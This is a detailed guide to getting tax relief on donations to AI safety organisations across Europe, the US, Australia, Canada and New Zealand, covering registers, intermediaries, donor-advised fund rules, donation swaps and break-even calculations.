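Since January 2024, charities in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway that meet the German requirements have been able to apply to join Germany's register of organisations that can receive deductible gifts (Haus des Stiftens' *Das neue Zuwendungsempfängerregister*). A registered charity can issue official German receipts, which tax offices accept, according to Tiefgang's *Klarheit bei Gemeinnützigkeit*. This is easier because the charity proves its eligibility once, instead of every donor having to do so separately.

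The application is in German, and signing up for the online portal can take six weeks, according to the Bundeszentralamt für Steuern, the federal tax office that runs the register. PauseAI Global could apply because it is a Dutch organisation, but it currently tells German donors that direct gifts aren't deductible.

Charities in Switzerland, Britain and the United States can't use the register. German law gives relief on gifts to a foreign charity only if the charity's country has agreed to exchange tax information and to help collect German tax. The Munich tax court (FG München) found in its *Urteil v. 31.03.2022* (2022) that Switzerland did not meet both conditions in 2017.

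Germany's top tax court has since ruled that Germany may apply its own charity requirements to a gift to a Swiss foundation, and that the donor has to prove the foundation meets them, according to BDO's *Quo vadis Gemeinnützigkeit* (2026). *Spenden ins Ausland* (2026), a note on the ruling by the taxpayers' association Bund der Steuerzahler, lists the evidence: the organisation's statutes, details of how it is actually run, and records of how it used its money.

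Donors can avoid most of these difficulties by giving to a German charity that passes the money on. CMS explains that such a charity can fund organisations anywhere in the world if its statutes allow this. The foreign recipient doesn't have to meet every German condition, as long as it uses the money for purposes that German law supports. The German charity has to prove this, and the donor gets a German receipt. The recipient must be an organisation, so this route doesn't suit a gift meant for an individual researcher.

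Some donors give without tax relief. In *Donating to EA Funds from Germany*, zwiebrot asked how to support EA Funds, and one commenter recommended giving directly if the donor thought its funds were more than 50% better than the best deductible option. That threshold is right for a donor with a marginal tax rate of about 33%. At 42%, the fund would have to be 72% better.

### The Netherlands

The Netherlands is the most open of the countries in the OECD's survey. It lets charities from anywhere in the world register as ANBIs on the same terms as Dutch ones, provided they meet the conditions in Dutch tax law, which include showing that the people involved are fit and proper.

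This is how Giving What We Can UK, a registered charity in England and Wales, can also be an ANBI. Giving What We Can lists its Dutch registration number as 827647232. Dutch donors who use the platform give to the British charity and can deduct the gift because the Netherlands recognises that charity directly. The arrangement doesn't depend on the Persche judgment, so Britain doesn't need to be in the EU.

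American charities can also register for ANBI status. MIRI and BERI have it, so Dutch donors can deduct direct gifts to either, as well as gifts to PauseAI Global. They can also support the Center on Long-Term Risk and Forethought through Giving What We Can.

Giving What We Can's partners in different countries support different projects, so Dutch donors should select the Netherlands as their country when they pay and check that their chosen project is still available, particularly if it is the Transformative AI Fund. Switching to another country's partner may make a project available, but the donor may lose the tax relief.

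#### Ordinary gifts and five-year agreements

Dutch donors can deduct ordinary gifts only above a floor and up to a ceiling, both based on their income. The floor doesn't apply if they sign a periodic gift agreement, in which they promise to give the same amount every year for at least five years.

Suppose a donor gives €1,000 a year, has a floor of €500 and saves 37 cents in tax for each euro deducted. These figures are illustrative, and donors can check their own floor and rate with the Dutch tax authority. An ordinary gift saves €185 a year, because only the €500 above the floor is deductible, while the same gift under a five-year agreement saves €370. Over five years, the agreement saves €1,850 instead of €925.

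A donor who doesn't want to commit for five years could make all five gifts at once. The floor would then apply only once, and the €5,000 gift would save €1,665 if it fit under the ceiling. That is most of what an agreement would save, but the donor needs to have all the money now.

Five years is a long commitment in AI safety, where two of the main public funds closed to donors in 2026 alone. Before signing, a donor should ask what happens if the organisation closes or the donor loses their job. An agreement with Giving What We Can may be more flexible than one with a single research group, but only if it lets donors change which projects they support, so they should ask about that too.

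### France

France's 66% tax credit makes giving cheaper than in Germany or the Netherlands. A €1,000 gift costs a donor who can use the whole credit €340, so a project that doesn't qualify has to do almost three times as much good per euro it receives to match one that does.

However, no AI safety organisation in France publicly confirms that donors can get this credit. The most likely candidate is the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), which the French organisation EffiSciences set up in Paris in May 2024. *Announcing CeSIA* describes its work as education, research and policy advice. CeSIA created the ML4Good training camps, which others have repeated a dozen times around the world, and it teaches accredited university courses in AI safety.

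Although teaching and research are common charitable purposes, they don't establish CeSIA's tax status. Donors should ask whether CeSIA or EffiSciences can issue a French tax receipt (*reçu fiscal*). They can also ask whether the organisation has a ruling from the tax authority confirming that gifts to it qualify. An organisation can request this ruling before it issues any receipts, according to the authority's website, impots.gouv.fr.

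CeSIA has also raised money on Manifund, where one would-be donor missed the deadline and asked for another way to give. Manifund is an American charity, so it can't issue a French receipt. PauseAI suggests that French donors give through a French foundation or association that makes grants abroad.

The table compares a €1,000 gift in the three countries, using the same assumptions as above.

| Donor | Tax saved | Net cost per €1 | Break-even ratio | AI safety recipients |
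|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 42% marginal rate | €420 | €0.58 | 1.72 | COAI Research; possibly Effektiv Spenden's long-term future fund |
| Netherlands, ordinary gift | €185 | €0.82 | 1.23 | PauseAI Global, MIRI, BERI, Center on Long-Term Risk, Forethought |
| Netherlands, five-year agreement | €370 | €0.63 | 1.59 | The same, if they offer agreements |
| France | €660 | €0.34 | 2.94 | None confirmed |

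### How one charity takes gifts from several countries

The London-based Center on Long-Term Risk has no branch in most of its donors' countries. Its donation page sends most people to Giving What We Can, where donors in Britain, the United States and the Netherlands can get tax relief on gifts of ordinary size. Donors elsewhere can use the same link but get no tax relief.

Germany and Switzerland are partial exceptions. Donors there who give more than €20,000 can get tax relief by giving through Effektiv Spenden, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk. For a German donor with an income of €110,000 and a marginal rate of 42%, a €1,000 gift to the centre costs the full €1,000. A €21,000 gift through Effektiv Spenden is within the 20% limit and saves €8,820 in tax, so it costs €12,180, or €0.58 per euro given, before any fees.

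The donor could save up to pass the threshold, but at €3,000 a year that would take seven years. The centre would have to wait for the money, and the rules might change in the meantime. For most German donors of this size, the realistic choice is between giving to the centre without tax relief and giving to COAI Research with it.

MIRI has nearly the same threshold for gifts through Effektiv Spenden, which suggests that the platform sets it. The threshold probably exists because a German charity must document how a foreign recipient uses its money, which takes almost as much work for a small grant as for a large one.

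German and Swiss donors used to have an easier route through the Effective Altruism Foundation, the parent body of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which accepted gifts that were deductible in both countries. The foundation also passed on donations to other organisations until the end of 2020 in Germany and the end of 2021 in Switzerland. Effektiv Spenden then took over that service, according to the foundation's *Effektiv Spenden takes over EAF’s donation regranting service*. The foundation put any later gifts towards the centre.

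### Switzerland, the Nordic countries and Luxembourg

**Switzerland** is not in the EU, so the Persche judgment doesn't bind it, and it gives no tax relief on direct gifts to foreign charities. The OECD found that most cantons can charge gift tax on such gifts unless the canton has an agreement with the charity's country. Almost all cantons have an agreement with France, but only some have one with Germany or the United States. A donor in Zurich who sends CHF 1,000 to an institute in London gets no deduction, and the canton may tax the gift.

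Large donors can support MIRI or the Center on Long-Term Risk through Effektiv Spenden. MIRI gives the minimum donation as CHF 20,000, while the Center on Long-Term Risk gives it in euros. No AI safety recipient publicly confirms that smaller gifts qualify for Swiss tax relief.

**Sweden, Norway and Finland** generally give tax relief only for gifts to organisations that their authorities have approved. The OECD's survey lists all three as open to charities from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, but a foreign charity has to register or show that it is comparable to a domestic one. PauseAI, however, tells Norwegian donors that foreign charities don't qualify. In either case, donors get no Norwegian relief for gifts to a charity that Norway hasn't approved.

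Norway has a national giving platform, Gi Effektivt, which offers tax relief. But it raises money for GiveWell's recommended charities, according to the EA Forum's *GiEffektivt.no*, and these work on global health. Finland limits relief to cash gifts and a narrower range of purposes. None of the Nordic countries, including Denmark, has an AI safety recipient that publicly confirms tax relief for local donors.

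**Luxembourg** lets donors deduct gifts totalling at least €120 a year, up to the lower of 20% of net taxable income and €1 million. Donors can carry any excess forward for two years. At a marginal rate of 39%, a €1,000 gift saves €390 in tax, a net cost of €0.61 per euro given.

Luxembourg applies the Persche rule more generously than Germany. It accepts charities in other EU countries if their home country recognises them and gives tax relief on gifts to them. The tax office normally asks for proof only if it has doubts. COAI Research seems to meet these conditions, although it tells donors in other EU countries only that relief "may apply". A donor could ask COAI to certify its German status and keep the certificate with the bank statement. For a larger gift, it is worth asking the tax office for a written ruling first. British charities don't qualify.

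### Other European countries

In most other EU countries, a donor's best option is to give to a domestic charity that will make the grant. *Transnational Giving* (Strachwitz, Schwager and Duhse, 2024) describes a network of European foundations that do this for one another's donors. MIRI also offers donors in Czechia the Effektiv Spenden route for gifts above €20,000.

Belgium decides on foreign charities case by case, but donors can ask the central tax authority for a ruling. Latvia also requires a tax treaty with the charity's country. Hungary gives relief only to companies. The OECD found that Slovakia gives no relief even for gifts to domestic charities, so donors there lose no tax benefit by choosing a foreign one.

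## Giving to an organisation in another country

A donor who wants tax relief on a gift abroad usually has to give to a charity at home, which then makes its own grant to the foreign organisation. This intermediary charity must be free not to make the grant. It may also charge a fee or set a minimum gift size.

Governments have practical reasons to deny relief on direct gifts abroad. They lose tax revenue while much of the benefit may go to another country, and they can't easily inspect a foreign charity or punish it for misusing the money. The tax office can check a domestic intermediary's books and withdraw its charitable status. Within the EU, donors can rely on the Persche judgment to claim relief on direct gifts, but they have to prove that the foreign charity qualifies.

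Most countries in the OECD's survey let their own charities work abroad, although Latvia did not and some others set conditions. In Singapore, for example, a charity that raises money from the public for use abroad can normally send no more than 20% of it out of the country.

### When an American charity is only a conduit

American charities can spend individuals' deductible gifts anywhere in the world. But donors get no deduction if the charity is a mere conduit, meaning that it just passes their money to a foreign organisation. In its 1963 ruling, the IRS applied this rule to five arrangements:

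| Arrangement | Can donors deduct their gifts? |
|---|---|
| A foreign organisation sets up an American charity to raise money and send it whatever is left after costs | No |
| Americans set up a charity whose charter tells it to send its gifts to one foreign organisation | No |
| An existing American charity runs a campaign for a foreign organisation and tells donors the money will go there | No |
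| An American charity reviews foreign projects and pays for the ones it approves from its general funds | Yes |
| An American charity sends money to a foreign subsidiary that it fully controls | Yes |

In the first three cases, the American charity had already committed to sending the money abroad, so the IRS treated the foreign organisation as the real recipient. In the fourth, the charity made its own choice, and in the fifth, the subsidiary was only its administrative arm.

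The 1963 ruling left some doubt about whether a charity could raise money for one particular foreign project. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 66-79* (1966) allows this if the charity has reviewed the project, approved it as part of its own charitable work and kept control of the money. The IRS's *INFO 2009-0026* (2009), a letter to a member of Congress, notes that the charity's board in the 1966 case could withdraw its approval at any time.

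Suppose some Americans want to support an alignment institute in Berlin. If they set up a charity whose charter requires it to forward every gift to the institute, donors get no deduction. If the charity's board instead reviews the institute's research plan, approves an $80,000 project and can stop the payments, gifts for that project should be deductible. The charity can name the project when it asks for donations, but it should also tell donors that the board may use their money for something else.

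A charity that ignores the rule risks its own tax-exempt status as well as its donors' deductions. EY (2018) describes one that lost its exemption after it collected money in the United States and passed it to a foreign organisation without controlling how the organisation used it. The charity also had no records of what happened to the money.

### Equivalency determination and expenditure responsibility

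Private foundations and DAF sponsors face stricter rules than other American charities when they pay a foreign organisation. They normally have to either determine that the recipient is equivalent to a US public charity, known as an equivalency determination, or exercise expenditure responsibility over the grant. Other public charities can make foreign grants without either procedure, but they still need to control the money and keep records.

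An equivalency determination usually goes like this:

1. The foreign organisation completes an affidavit, a sworn statement about its purposes, activities and finances. It also supplies its statutes and accounts, with translations if necessary.
2. A qualified tax practitioner, such as a lawyer or accountant, checks whether the organisation would meet the American conditions. These include charitable purposes, no private profit, limits on lobbying and, for many charities, enough support from the public.
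3. The practitioner gives written advice. According to JD Supra, it must contain enough facts and analysis for the IRS to reach the same conclusion.
4. The grantmaker decides in good faith whether the organisation qualifies. Adler & Colvin's *IRS Releases Revenue Procedure 2017-53 on Foreign Public Charity Equivalence Determinations* (2017) explains that a foundation can then typically count the grant toward its required yearly spending.
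5. The grantmaker gets new advice when the old advice expires.

The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2017-53* (2017) sets out what the advice should cover, and DAF sponsors can rely on it too. The advice doesn't last long. In an example from EY (2017), a foundation that received advice about a new organisation in January 2017 could use it for grants in 2017 and 2018 but not in 2019. An older organisation can also pass the public-support test for one five-year period and fail it for the next, which is a risk for an institute that gets most of its money from one wealthy donor.

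According to PauseAI's *Tax deductible donations*, PauseAI Global has an equivalency determination from NGOsource, which prepares them for American grantmakers. An American may therefore be able to support it from a donor-advised fund, if the fund's sponsor makes foreign grants.

Expenditure responsibility covers one grant instead of the organisation as a whole:

1. Before paying, the grantmaker looks into the recipient's managers, record and ability to carry out the project.
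2. Both sides sign an agreement that states the charitable purpose, rules out forbidden uses such as election campaigns, and requires the recipient to return any money it misuses.
3. The recipient keeps the grant separate from its other money and records what it buys.
4. The recipient reports at least once a year until it has spent the grant. If it misuses the money, the grantmaker stops paying and tries to recover what it can.
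5. The grantmaker reports the grant to the IRS.

This route suits a single project at an organisation that wouldn't qualify as a public charity, such as a company that builds a free tool for testing AI models. An equivalency determination is better for a foreign charity that needs general support or expects grants from several American funders.

The cost of both procedures depends on the organisation and who does the work, but it isn't much lower for small grants. For instance, $3,000 for advice and translations would use up 60% of a $5,000 grant but only 3% of a $100,000 grant. A donor should ask the DAF sponsor whether it charges for this work and whether a suitable determination already exists.

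With an equivalency determination, most of the delay comes before the first payment, while the organisation gathers its documents. A grant made under expenditure responsibility can start sooner but requires reports for as long as the project lasts, so a two-year grant needs at least two.

### Choosing an intermediary

**"Friends of" charities** raise money in one country for an institution in another. Americans for Oxford, for example, supports the University of Oxford. If the institution already has such a charity, giving through it is often the simplest choice. Carters' *Maintaining “Control and Discretion” in the United States* stresses that an "American Friends of" organisation must keep control over every payment it makes. Setting up a new charity for a handful of donors rarely makes sense, because it needs its own board, accounts and tax filings.

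**CAF America**, a US public charity that makes grants to organisations abroad, can help American donors whose chosen organisation has no "friends of" charity. PauseAI suggests that donors in Britain use the Charities Aid Foundation (CAF) to support PauseAI Global. In both countries, donors should ask what the minimum gift is and what a foreign grant costs in full, because the fee may differ from that for a domestic donation.

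**The King Baudouin Foundation**, based in Brussels, does similar work for European donors. *How to make a tax deductible donation*, a guide for people who sponsor participants in a fundraising race, directs donors in Belgium, Denmark, France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands to this foundation, and donors in Germany to the Maecenata Foundation. The guide offers these routes only for gifts above €200, far less than the €20,000 that the Center on Long-Term Risk asks of German donors who use Effektiv Spenden. An AI safety organisation would need its own arrangement with one of the foundations before its donors could use these routes.

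**Transnational Giving Europe** is a network of foundations. A donor gives to the partner in their own country, which issues the tax receipt, and the money then goes to the organisation abroad. Older guides may list partners that no longer take part or no longer accept small gifts, so donors should check with the foundation that will issue the receipt before paying.

**Dual-qualified funds**, such as CAF's American Donor Fund, are for people who owe tax in both the United States and Britain. A gift can earn tax relief in both countries, and the donor later recommends grants from the fund, much as with a DAF.

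Not every American in Britain needs a dual-qualified fund. Suppose a donor owes £30,000 of British tax and, before credits, £22,000 of US tax on the same income. The United States gives credit for the British tax, so the donor owes nothing there. If a gift to a British charity cuts the British tax by £2,000, the remaining £28,000 still covers the US tax, and a US deduction would save nothing. A dual-qualified fund becomes useful if the gift is large enough to bring the British tax below the US tax, or if the donor owes US tax on American income that the credit can't offset.

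#### What a 5% fee does to a €5,000 gift

Suppose a German donor with a marginal tax rate of 42% gives €5,000 to a German intermediary that charges 5%. The donor saves €2,100 in tax, so the donation costs them €2,900. The intermediary keeps €250 and grants €4,750 to the foreign organisation.

| Route | Donor gives up | Recipient gets | Net cost per €1 | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gift without relief | €5,000 | €5,000 | €1.00 | 1.00 |
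| Intermediary with no fee | €2,900 | €5,000 | €0.58 | 1.72 |
| Intermediary with a 5% fee | €2,900 | €4,750 | €0.61 | 1.64 |
| Intermediary with a 10% fee | €2,900 | €4,500 | €0.64 | 1.55 |

Percentage fees at these levels are small compared with the tax saving. Getting €4,750 to the organisation directly would cost the donor €1,850 more.

A flat fee can matter more. If an intermediary took €50 from a €200 gift, the recipient would get €150 and the same donor would give up €116, a net cost of €0.77 per euro received. Bank charges and currency conversion can reduce the amount further, so donors should ask how much will arrive in the recipient's account.

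### The Giving What We Can platform

Donors in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands can use Giving What We Can's platform to support a limited list of AI safety organisations and funds. Donations from Americans go to Giving What We Can USA (EIN 93-3629215), while those from British and Dutch donors go to a separate charity, Giving What We Can UK.

Giving What We Can calls these charities its funding partners. Each one receives the gifts, does its own checks and makes the grants. It usually follows the donor's choice but "must retain final discretion". If, for example, a project closes or sanctions prevent a payment, the partner works with Giving What We Can and outside evaluators to look for a similar project.

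Giving What We Can's donation platform is cheaper than most intermediaries because it has separate funding for its running costs. According to *What fees are charged on donations?*, bank transfers are free, and donors who use a card or direct debit pay only the payment company's fees. Listed organisations pay no fees.

#### Which programmes it kept

The platform became independent of its fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures, on August 31, 2024 (Giving What We Can, 2024). The new charities couldn't take over the old list, so every programme had to join again.

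The list that Giving What We Can published during the move has 73 entries. Those most relevant to AI safety include:

- the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley
- GovAI
- the Center on Long-Term Risk's own work and its grantmaking fund
- the Long-Term Future Fund
- broader funds for catastrophic risks run by Longview, Founders Pledge and Giving What We Can itself.

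*GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) announced that Giving What We Can was dropping its planned Canadian charity, its Australian partnership and its donor lottery, in which one donor won the right to direct everyone's money. The organisation also stopped hosting funds for outside advisers, who recommended grants that Giving What We Can then paid to each recipient. This arrangement was expensive and carried legal risks. New funds on the platform must now receive the money and make the grants themselves.

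Giving What We Can's *Donation platform* lists 10 recommended programmes and 53 others for 2026. Eleven of the others work on catastrophic risks, which include nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. Giving What We Can also suggests alternatives to the Long-Term Future Fund and the Emerging Challenges Fund, which are both closing. These include the Transformative AI Fund and Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, but Giving What We Can hasn't evaluated either.

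Donors with a recurring gift should check where it will go if the program they support closes. Giving What We Can's *What happens when a program is removed* explains that the platform normally switches such gifts to its own fund for the same cause and tries to tell the donor. Someone who gave monthly to an AI safety project could therefore end up supporting the broader Risks and Resilience Fund.

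Donations can also be delayed on their way through the platform. Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* records a $376,775 payment to the Long-Term Future Fund in December 2025, which included gifts from earlier months because EA Funds was merging with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

#### How an organisation gets listed

Giving What We Can's *2025 Inclusion Criteria* requires every programme to fit the platform's charitable scope, take a reasonably promising approach to an important problem and pose no major risk of accidental harm. A programme must also be expected to receive at least $25,000 a year through the platform, which thirty people could provide by each giving $70 a month.

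Programmes that Giving What We Can lists without recommending usually need to meet two of four further conditions:

- They have enough support from evaluators that look for highly effective charities.
- They offer an option that some donors could reasonably consider the most cost-effective.
- They evaluate effective charities, raise money for them or otherwise help people give effectively.
- They expect to raise at least $50,000 a year through the platform.

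Meeting two conditions doesn't guarantee a listing. Giving What We Can is stricter with programmes similar to those it already lists, but it also considers whether donors would otherwise have no tax-deductible way to give. That consideration should help foreign organisations and companies without charitable status, as long as their work is charitable.

In 2026, Giving What We Can accepted applications from programmes to join its donation platform from July 16 to August 16 and planned to decide by late August. It expected to add only a few programmes, most of them with a strong endorsement from an evaluator (Whitfield and Giving What We Can, *Applications open for new supported programs on the GWWC donation platform (2026)*). That standard is difficult for new AI safety groups to meet.

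Whitfield and Giving What We Can also warned that a listing doesn't usually bring in much money by itself. It mainly helps organisations that already have supporters and can send them to the platform. A three-person team with a few small donors would probably do better to look for a fiscal sponsor.

### Donation swaps

In a donation swap, two donors in different countries each give to the charity the other prefers. Suppose a German donor wants to support the Center for AI Safety, and an American is happy to support a global health charity that can issue German receipts. The German gives €5,000 to the health charity, the American gives the same value to the Center for AI Safety, and each claims tax relief at home.

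If the German donor's marginal tax rate is 42%, the swap costs them a net €2,900 and gets the full €5,000 to the Center for AI Safety. That is €0.58 per euro received, slightly less than through an intermediary with a 5% fee.

In a donation swap, the American donor usually gains much less than the partner abroad. Many popular global health charities can already receive tax-deductible gifts in the United States, so the American could support one without a swap. Donors in this position mostly take part as a favour, which makes partners harder to find.

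Swaps also depend on trust. One donor may pay and then discover that the other has changed their mind, and the charity has no reason to return the gift. Splitting a large swap into smaller payments limits the possible loss. The donors should also agree on an exchange rate and send each other proof of payment.

A written contract would give more protection but could weaken both donors' claims for tax relief, because a more binding arrangement makes it easier for a tax office to argue that each donor paid for something instead of making a gift. The IRS's 1963 ruling quotes the principle that taking "a devious path" doesn't change a tax result. That ruling was about conduits, but the IRS could try to apply the same principle to swaps. Donors who plan a large swap should get advice in both countries first.

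Volunteers in Christchurch, New Zealand, ran a website that matched donors from 15 countries so they could swap donations. They estimated that people in countries with few suitable charities gave about $2 million in 2017. If half of that got no tax relief, and the relief would have been worth 40%, donors or charities lost about $400,000. Some supporters with legal experience thought swaps were allowed in their own countries, but the volunteers had not confirmed this for every country. They eventually closed the service because hardly anyone used it.

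People still arrange swaps directly with each other. In *Donation swap with me please?*, Laughlin (2025) looked for partners for a gift of about AU$27,000 to an animal welfare fund, which wouldn't be tax-deductible in Australia. One reader offered to cover part of it the same day, and Laughlin later reported that the whole amount seemed to be covered. A public request works best for someone other donors already know.

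### Australia, Canada and New Zealand

#### Australia

Australian law allows deductible gifts for some overseas work, mainly poverty and disaster relief. A charity can set up a relief fund for a developing country if the foreign minister has approved the charity and recognised the country as developing. The law also provides for disasters elsewhere. An AI safety institute in London or San Francisco fits neither category. Australia exempts a few foreign charities from income tax, but the OECD found that even these can't receive deductible gifts.

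Until June 30, 2025, the last day of the Australian tax year, Australians could make deductible gifts to a limited number of programmes on Giving What We Can's platform through its partnership with Effective Altruism Australia (EAA). Donors can still give directly to EAA for global health and climate work. Laughlin's April 2025 list of deductible options includes malaria prevention, deworming, cash transfers and climate projects, but no AI safety organisation.

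An Australian donor's most promising domestic route is probably a university with AI safety researchers. The donor should ask whether the university will accept a gift for that research and issue a receipt. Otherwise, the donor can look for a swap partner or give without tax relief.

#### Canada

Canadians get a tax credit for gifts to a "qualified donee", which usually means a charity registered and resident in Canada. A foreign charity can register for 24 months if the Canadian government has given to it and it either provides disaster relief or urgent humanitarian aid, or does work in Canada's national interest. Only four had this status in the OECD's 2020 survey.

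Foreign universities have an easier route because they can register if their students ordinarily include Canadians. A donor may therefore be able to support an AI safety group at a registered university in Britain or the United States. The donor should find out whether the university can direct the gift to that group and whether it takes a share for overheads.

Canada's tax treaty with the United States gives Canadians a credit for gifts to American charities that would qualify in Canada, but only against tax on income from the United States. A donor whose income is all Canadian therefore gets no credit for a gift to the Center for AI Safety. The treaty makes an exception for gifts to a university that the donor or a family member attended, and the donor can use that credit against tax on Canadian income. A Canadian who studied at Berkeley might be able to use this exception for a gift to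 CHAI.

In 2025, Giving What We Can abandoned its Canadian charity project, which was in the late stages of applying for charitable status. The board then looked for someone to take over the project. Giving What We Can instead refers Canadian donors to RC Forward, a Canadian giving platform. Donors should check that RC Forward currently offers an AI safety option, because few of the organisations that Giving What We Can supports are registered in Canada.

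#### New Zealand

New Zealand keeps a list of foreign charities whose donors can get tax relief. To join it, a charity must relieve poverty, hunger, sickness or the damage from war or natural disasters, or help the economy or education of a developing country. About 120 charities were on the list in 2020. AI safety research in a rich country doesn't meet any of these criteria, even if the whole world might benefit.

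Giving What We Can's *New Zealand* directs donors to one local charity for global health and another for climate change. For other causes, its suggestions include a donation swap.

A New Zealand charity can send some money to other kinds of work abroad. It generally has to spend at least 75% of its funds in New Zealand for donors to get relief, but it can average the figure over three years. For example, a charity that spends NZ$100,000 a year could send NZ$15,000 abroad in the first year, NZ$20,000 in the second and NZ$40,000 in the third, because the total of NZ$75,000 is a quarter of its spending over the three years. A local AI safety charity could use this allowance to support researchers overseas, but it would need to spend at least three dollars in New Zealand for every dollar it sent abroad.

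## What small donors can fund, and when to give without tax relief

Someone with $500 for AI safety can deduct a gift to an established charity, but not a gift to a researcher they know. A donor with $50,000 has more options, because intermediaries will do the paperwork for a gift of that size. The table shows what an American can do with cash in 2026. "Relief" means the donor picks the recipient and can deduct the gift. "Fund chooses" means the gift is deductible only if a charity chooses the recipient. "No relief" means the donor must give from taxed income.

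| Recipient | $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established US charity | Relief | Relief | Relief |
| Foreign charity | Relief if a US charity already supports it, otherwise no relief | Same, or relief through a DAF if the sponsor makes foreign grants this small | Relief through a DAF or an intermediary such as CAF America |
| Project with a fiscal sponsor | Relief | Relief | Relief |
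| Individual researcher | Fund chooses | Fund chooses | Fund chooses, but the donor can propose someone |
| Company | Fund chooses | Fund chooses | Fund chooses, but the donor can propose an investment or loan |
| Advocacy group outside charitable status | No relief | No relief | No relief, except through a DAF for a charitable project |

On Manifund, donors with $500 or $5,000 can also suggest a researcher, but only one who has already posted a proposal.

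Many donors who are eligible for tax relief get little or none, because they take the standard deduction or their gifts fall under the 0.5% floor.

### Why the size of the gift matters

Minimum gifts such as Effektiv Spenden's €20,000 probably exist because checking a recipient costs about as much for a small gift as for a large one.

Through a donation platform, forty people who each gave €500 to the same organisation could share the cost of one check. But platforms have minimums too. Giving What We Can's is $25,000 a year for each programme, which a single donor with $50,000 could meet alone, but it would take fifty donors giving $500 each. Small donors can therefore use a platform to support an organisation only if it already has a following.

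Platforms can also list only charities that someone has had time to study. Giving What We Can acknowledges that its recommendations leave out some charities that may be extremely cost-effective, because no evaluator it trusts has investigated them. It can remove a programme at any time.

Small donors depend on very few intermediaries, and two of the main public funds closed in 2026. The ones that remain share applications. *Lightcone Commons* reports that the platform has imported recent proposals from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and a newer site, grantmaking.ai. This saves researchers work and lets more funders see each proposal. But if the same few evaluators advise most funders, a researcher they turn down may have nowhere else to apply.

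### What the law requires and what intermediaries choose

An intermediary can't waive the legal limits on deductible gifts, but it sets many other limits itself.

| Recipient | What US law requires | What intermediaries decide |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign charity | A US charity must control the money, and a DAF sponsor must also check the recipient | Whether to do the checks, for what size of gift and at what fee |
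| Project without its own charity | A charity must receive the gift and control its use | Which projects to sponsor, and any minimum fee or budget |
| Individual researcher | A charity must be free to refuse the grant, and a DAF sponsor owes a 20% tax if it pays a person from a DAF | Whether to fund individuals at all |
| Advocacy group | Charities can't support candidates and can fund only limited lobbying | Whether to fund the lobbying that the law allows |

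The penalties give intermediaries a reason to be stricter than the law requires. Under section 4966 of the tax code (reprinted by OpenJurist), a manager who knowingly approves an improper DAF grant can personally owe up to $10,000, but faces no penalty for turning down a borderline one.

Some DAF money reaches advocacy despite the limits on politics. In *Are Donor-Advised Funds Facilitating Opaque Giving to Politically Engaged Charities?*, Flannery and Mittendorf (2025) found that DAFs supplied 14.7% of contributions to charities that lobby or have ties to political organisations, compared with 9.4% at other charities. An American who wants to fund advocacy and get a deduction can therefore look for a 501(c)(3) that campaigns, such as PauseAI US.

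Giving up tax relief doesn't remove every barrier either. At one point in 2026, ControlAI was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more.

### How much better a gift without relief must be

Suppose a donor is willing to give up an amount *D* after tax, and a gift with relief has a net cost of *c* for each unit of money the recipient gets. A recipient with relief then gets *D*/*c*, and one without relief gets *D*. If each unit of money does *a* units of good at the first and *b* at the second, the two gifts are equally good when:

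*a* × *D*/*c* = *b* × *D*

Dividing both sides by *a* × *D* gives the break-even ratio, *b*/*a* = 1/*c*. The last column of the table compares a gift without relief to one with relief, assuming the donor gives up the same amount either way and each unit of money given without relief does twice as much good. A figure below 1 means the gift with relief still does more good.

| Donor | Net cost per 1 received | Break-even ratio | Good done by the gift without relief, if twice as effective |
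|---|---|---|---|
| US, takes the standard deduction, has already given $1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 times as much |
| US, deducts the full gift at 24% | 0.76 | 1.32 | 1.52 times |
| UK, 40% taxpayer | 0.60 | 1.67 | 1.20 times |
| UK, income between £100,000 and £125,140 (outside Scotland) | 0.40 | 2.50 | 0.80 times |
| France, 66% credit | 0.34 | 2.94 | 0.68 times |

Fees on the deductible route lower the ratio. For the American who deducts at 24%, a 5% fee reduces it from 1.32 to 1.25.

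The ratio can also change with how much of a year's giving the donor moves. The single donor from the earlier example has an AGI of $200,000 and $12,000 of other deductions, and gives $10,000 a year to charities. If the donor moves $1,000 of that to a recipient without relief, they lose $240 of tax savings, so the ratio is 1.32. If they move $9,000, they lose only $936, because they can still claim the deduction for non-itemisers on the remaining $1,000, and the ratio is 1.12.

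### EA Funds' twofold rule

EA Funds' *Donating effectively does not necessarily imply donating tax-deductibly* (2020) advises donors to forgo the deduction if they expect another gift to do at least twice as much good. In its example, a donor with a marginal rate of 25% can make a deductible gift of $100 at a net cost of $75. Giving $75 without a deduction to a charity abroad that is twice as effective would do 1.5 times as much good for the same net cost. Twice as much good is enough for nearly everyone whose only relief is an income tax deduction, because a gift has to be twice as effective to break even only at a marginal rate of 50%, and most people pay a lower rate.

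The rule is stricter than most Americans need. A donor who takes the standard deduction and has already given $1,000 loses no tax relief by choosing a slightly better gift. If they wait for one that is twice as good, they may turn down one that is 1.5 times as good. The same applies to people in Japan, South Korea, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa who are choosing between foreign charities, since PauseAI lists these countries as giving no tax relief on such gifts.

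The rule fails for donors whose relief is worth more than half the gift:

- British donors with incomes between £100,000 and £125,140 need a gift 2.5 times as good.
- French donors need one almost three times as good, although they may have to compare an AI safety project with a French charity in another field.
- Gifts of shares can have a ratio of about 2.4, both for an American founder in the top bracket and for a British 40% taxpayer whose shares have risen fivefold.
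- An employer's match multiplies the ratio. With a 1-for-1 match, an American who deducts at 24% needs a gift 2.63 times as good.

EA Funds' discussion also excludes money already in a DAF or a workplace giving scheme, where the donor no longer has this choice.

Transfer costs matter for small gifts abroad. EA Funds allows 3% for currency conversion and $25 for an American bank transfer. If the donor with a 25% rate sends $750 abroad instead of giving $1,000 at home, about $703 arrives, which raises the break-even ratio from 1.33 to 1.42. If the donor sends $75 instead of giving $100, less than $48 arrives and the ratio rises above 2. Paying the $75 by card would replace the $25 fee with one of about 2% and keep the ratio at 1.40.

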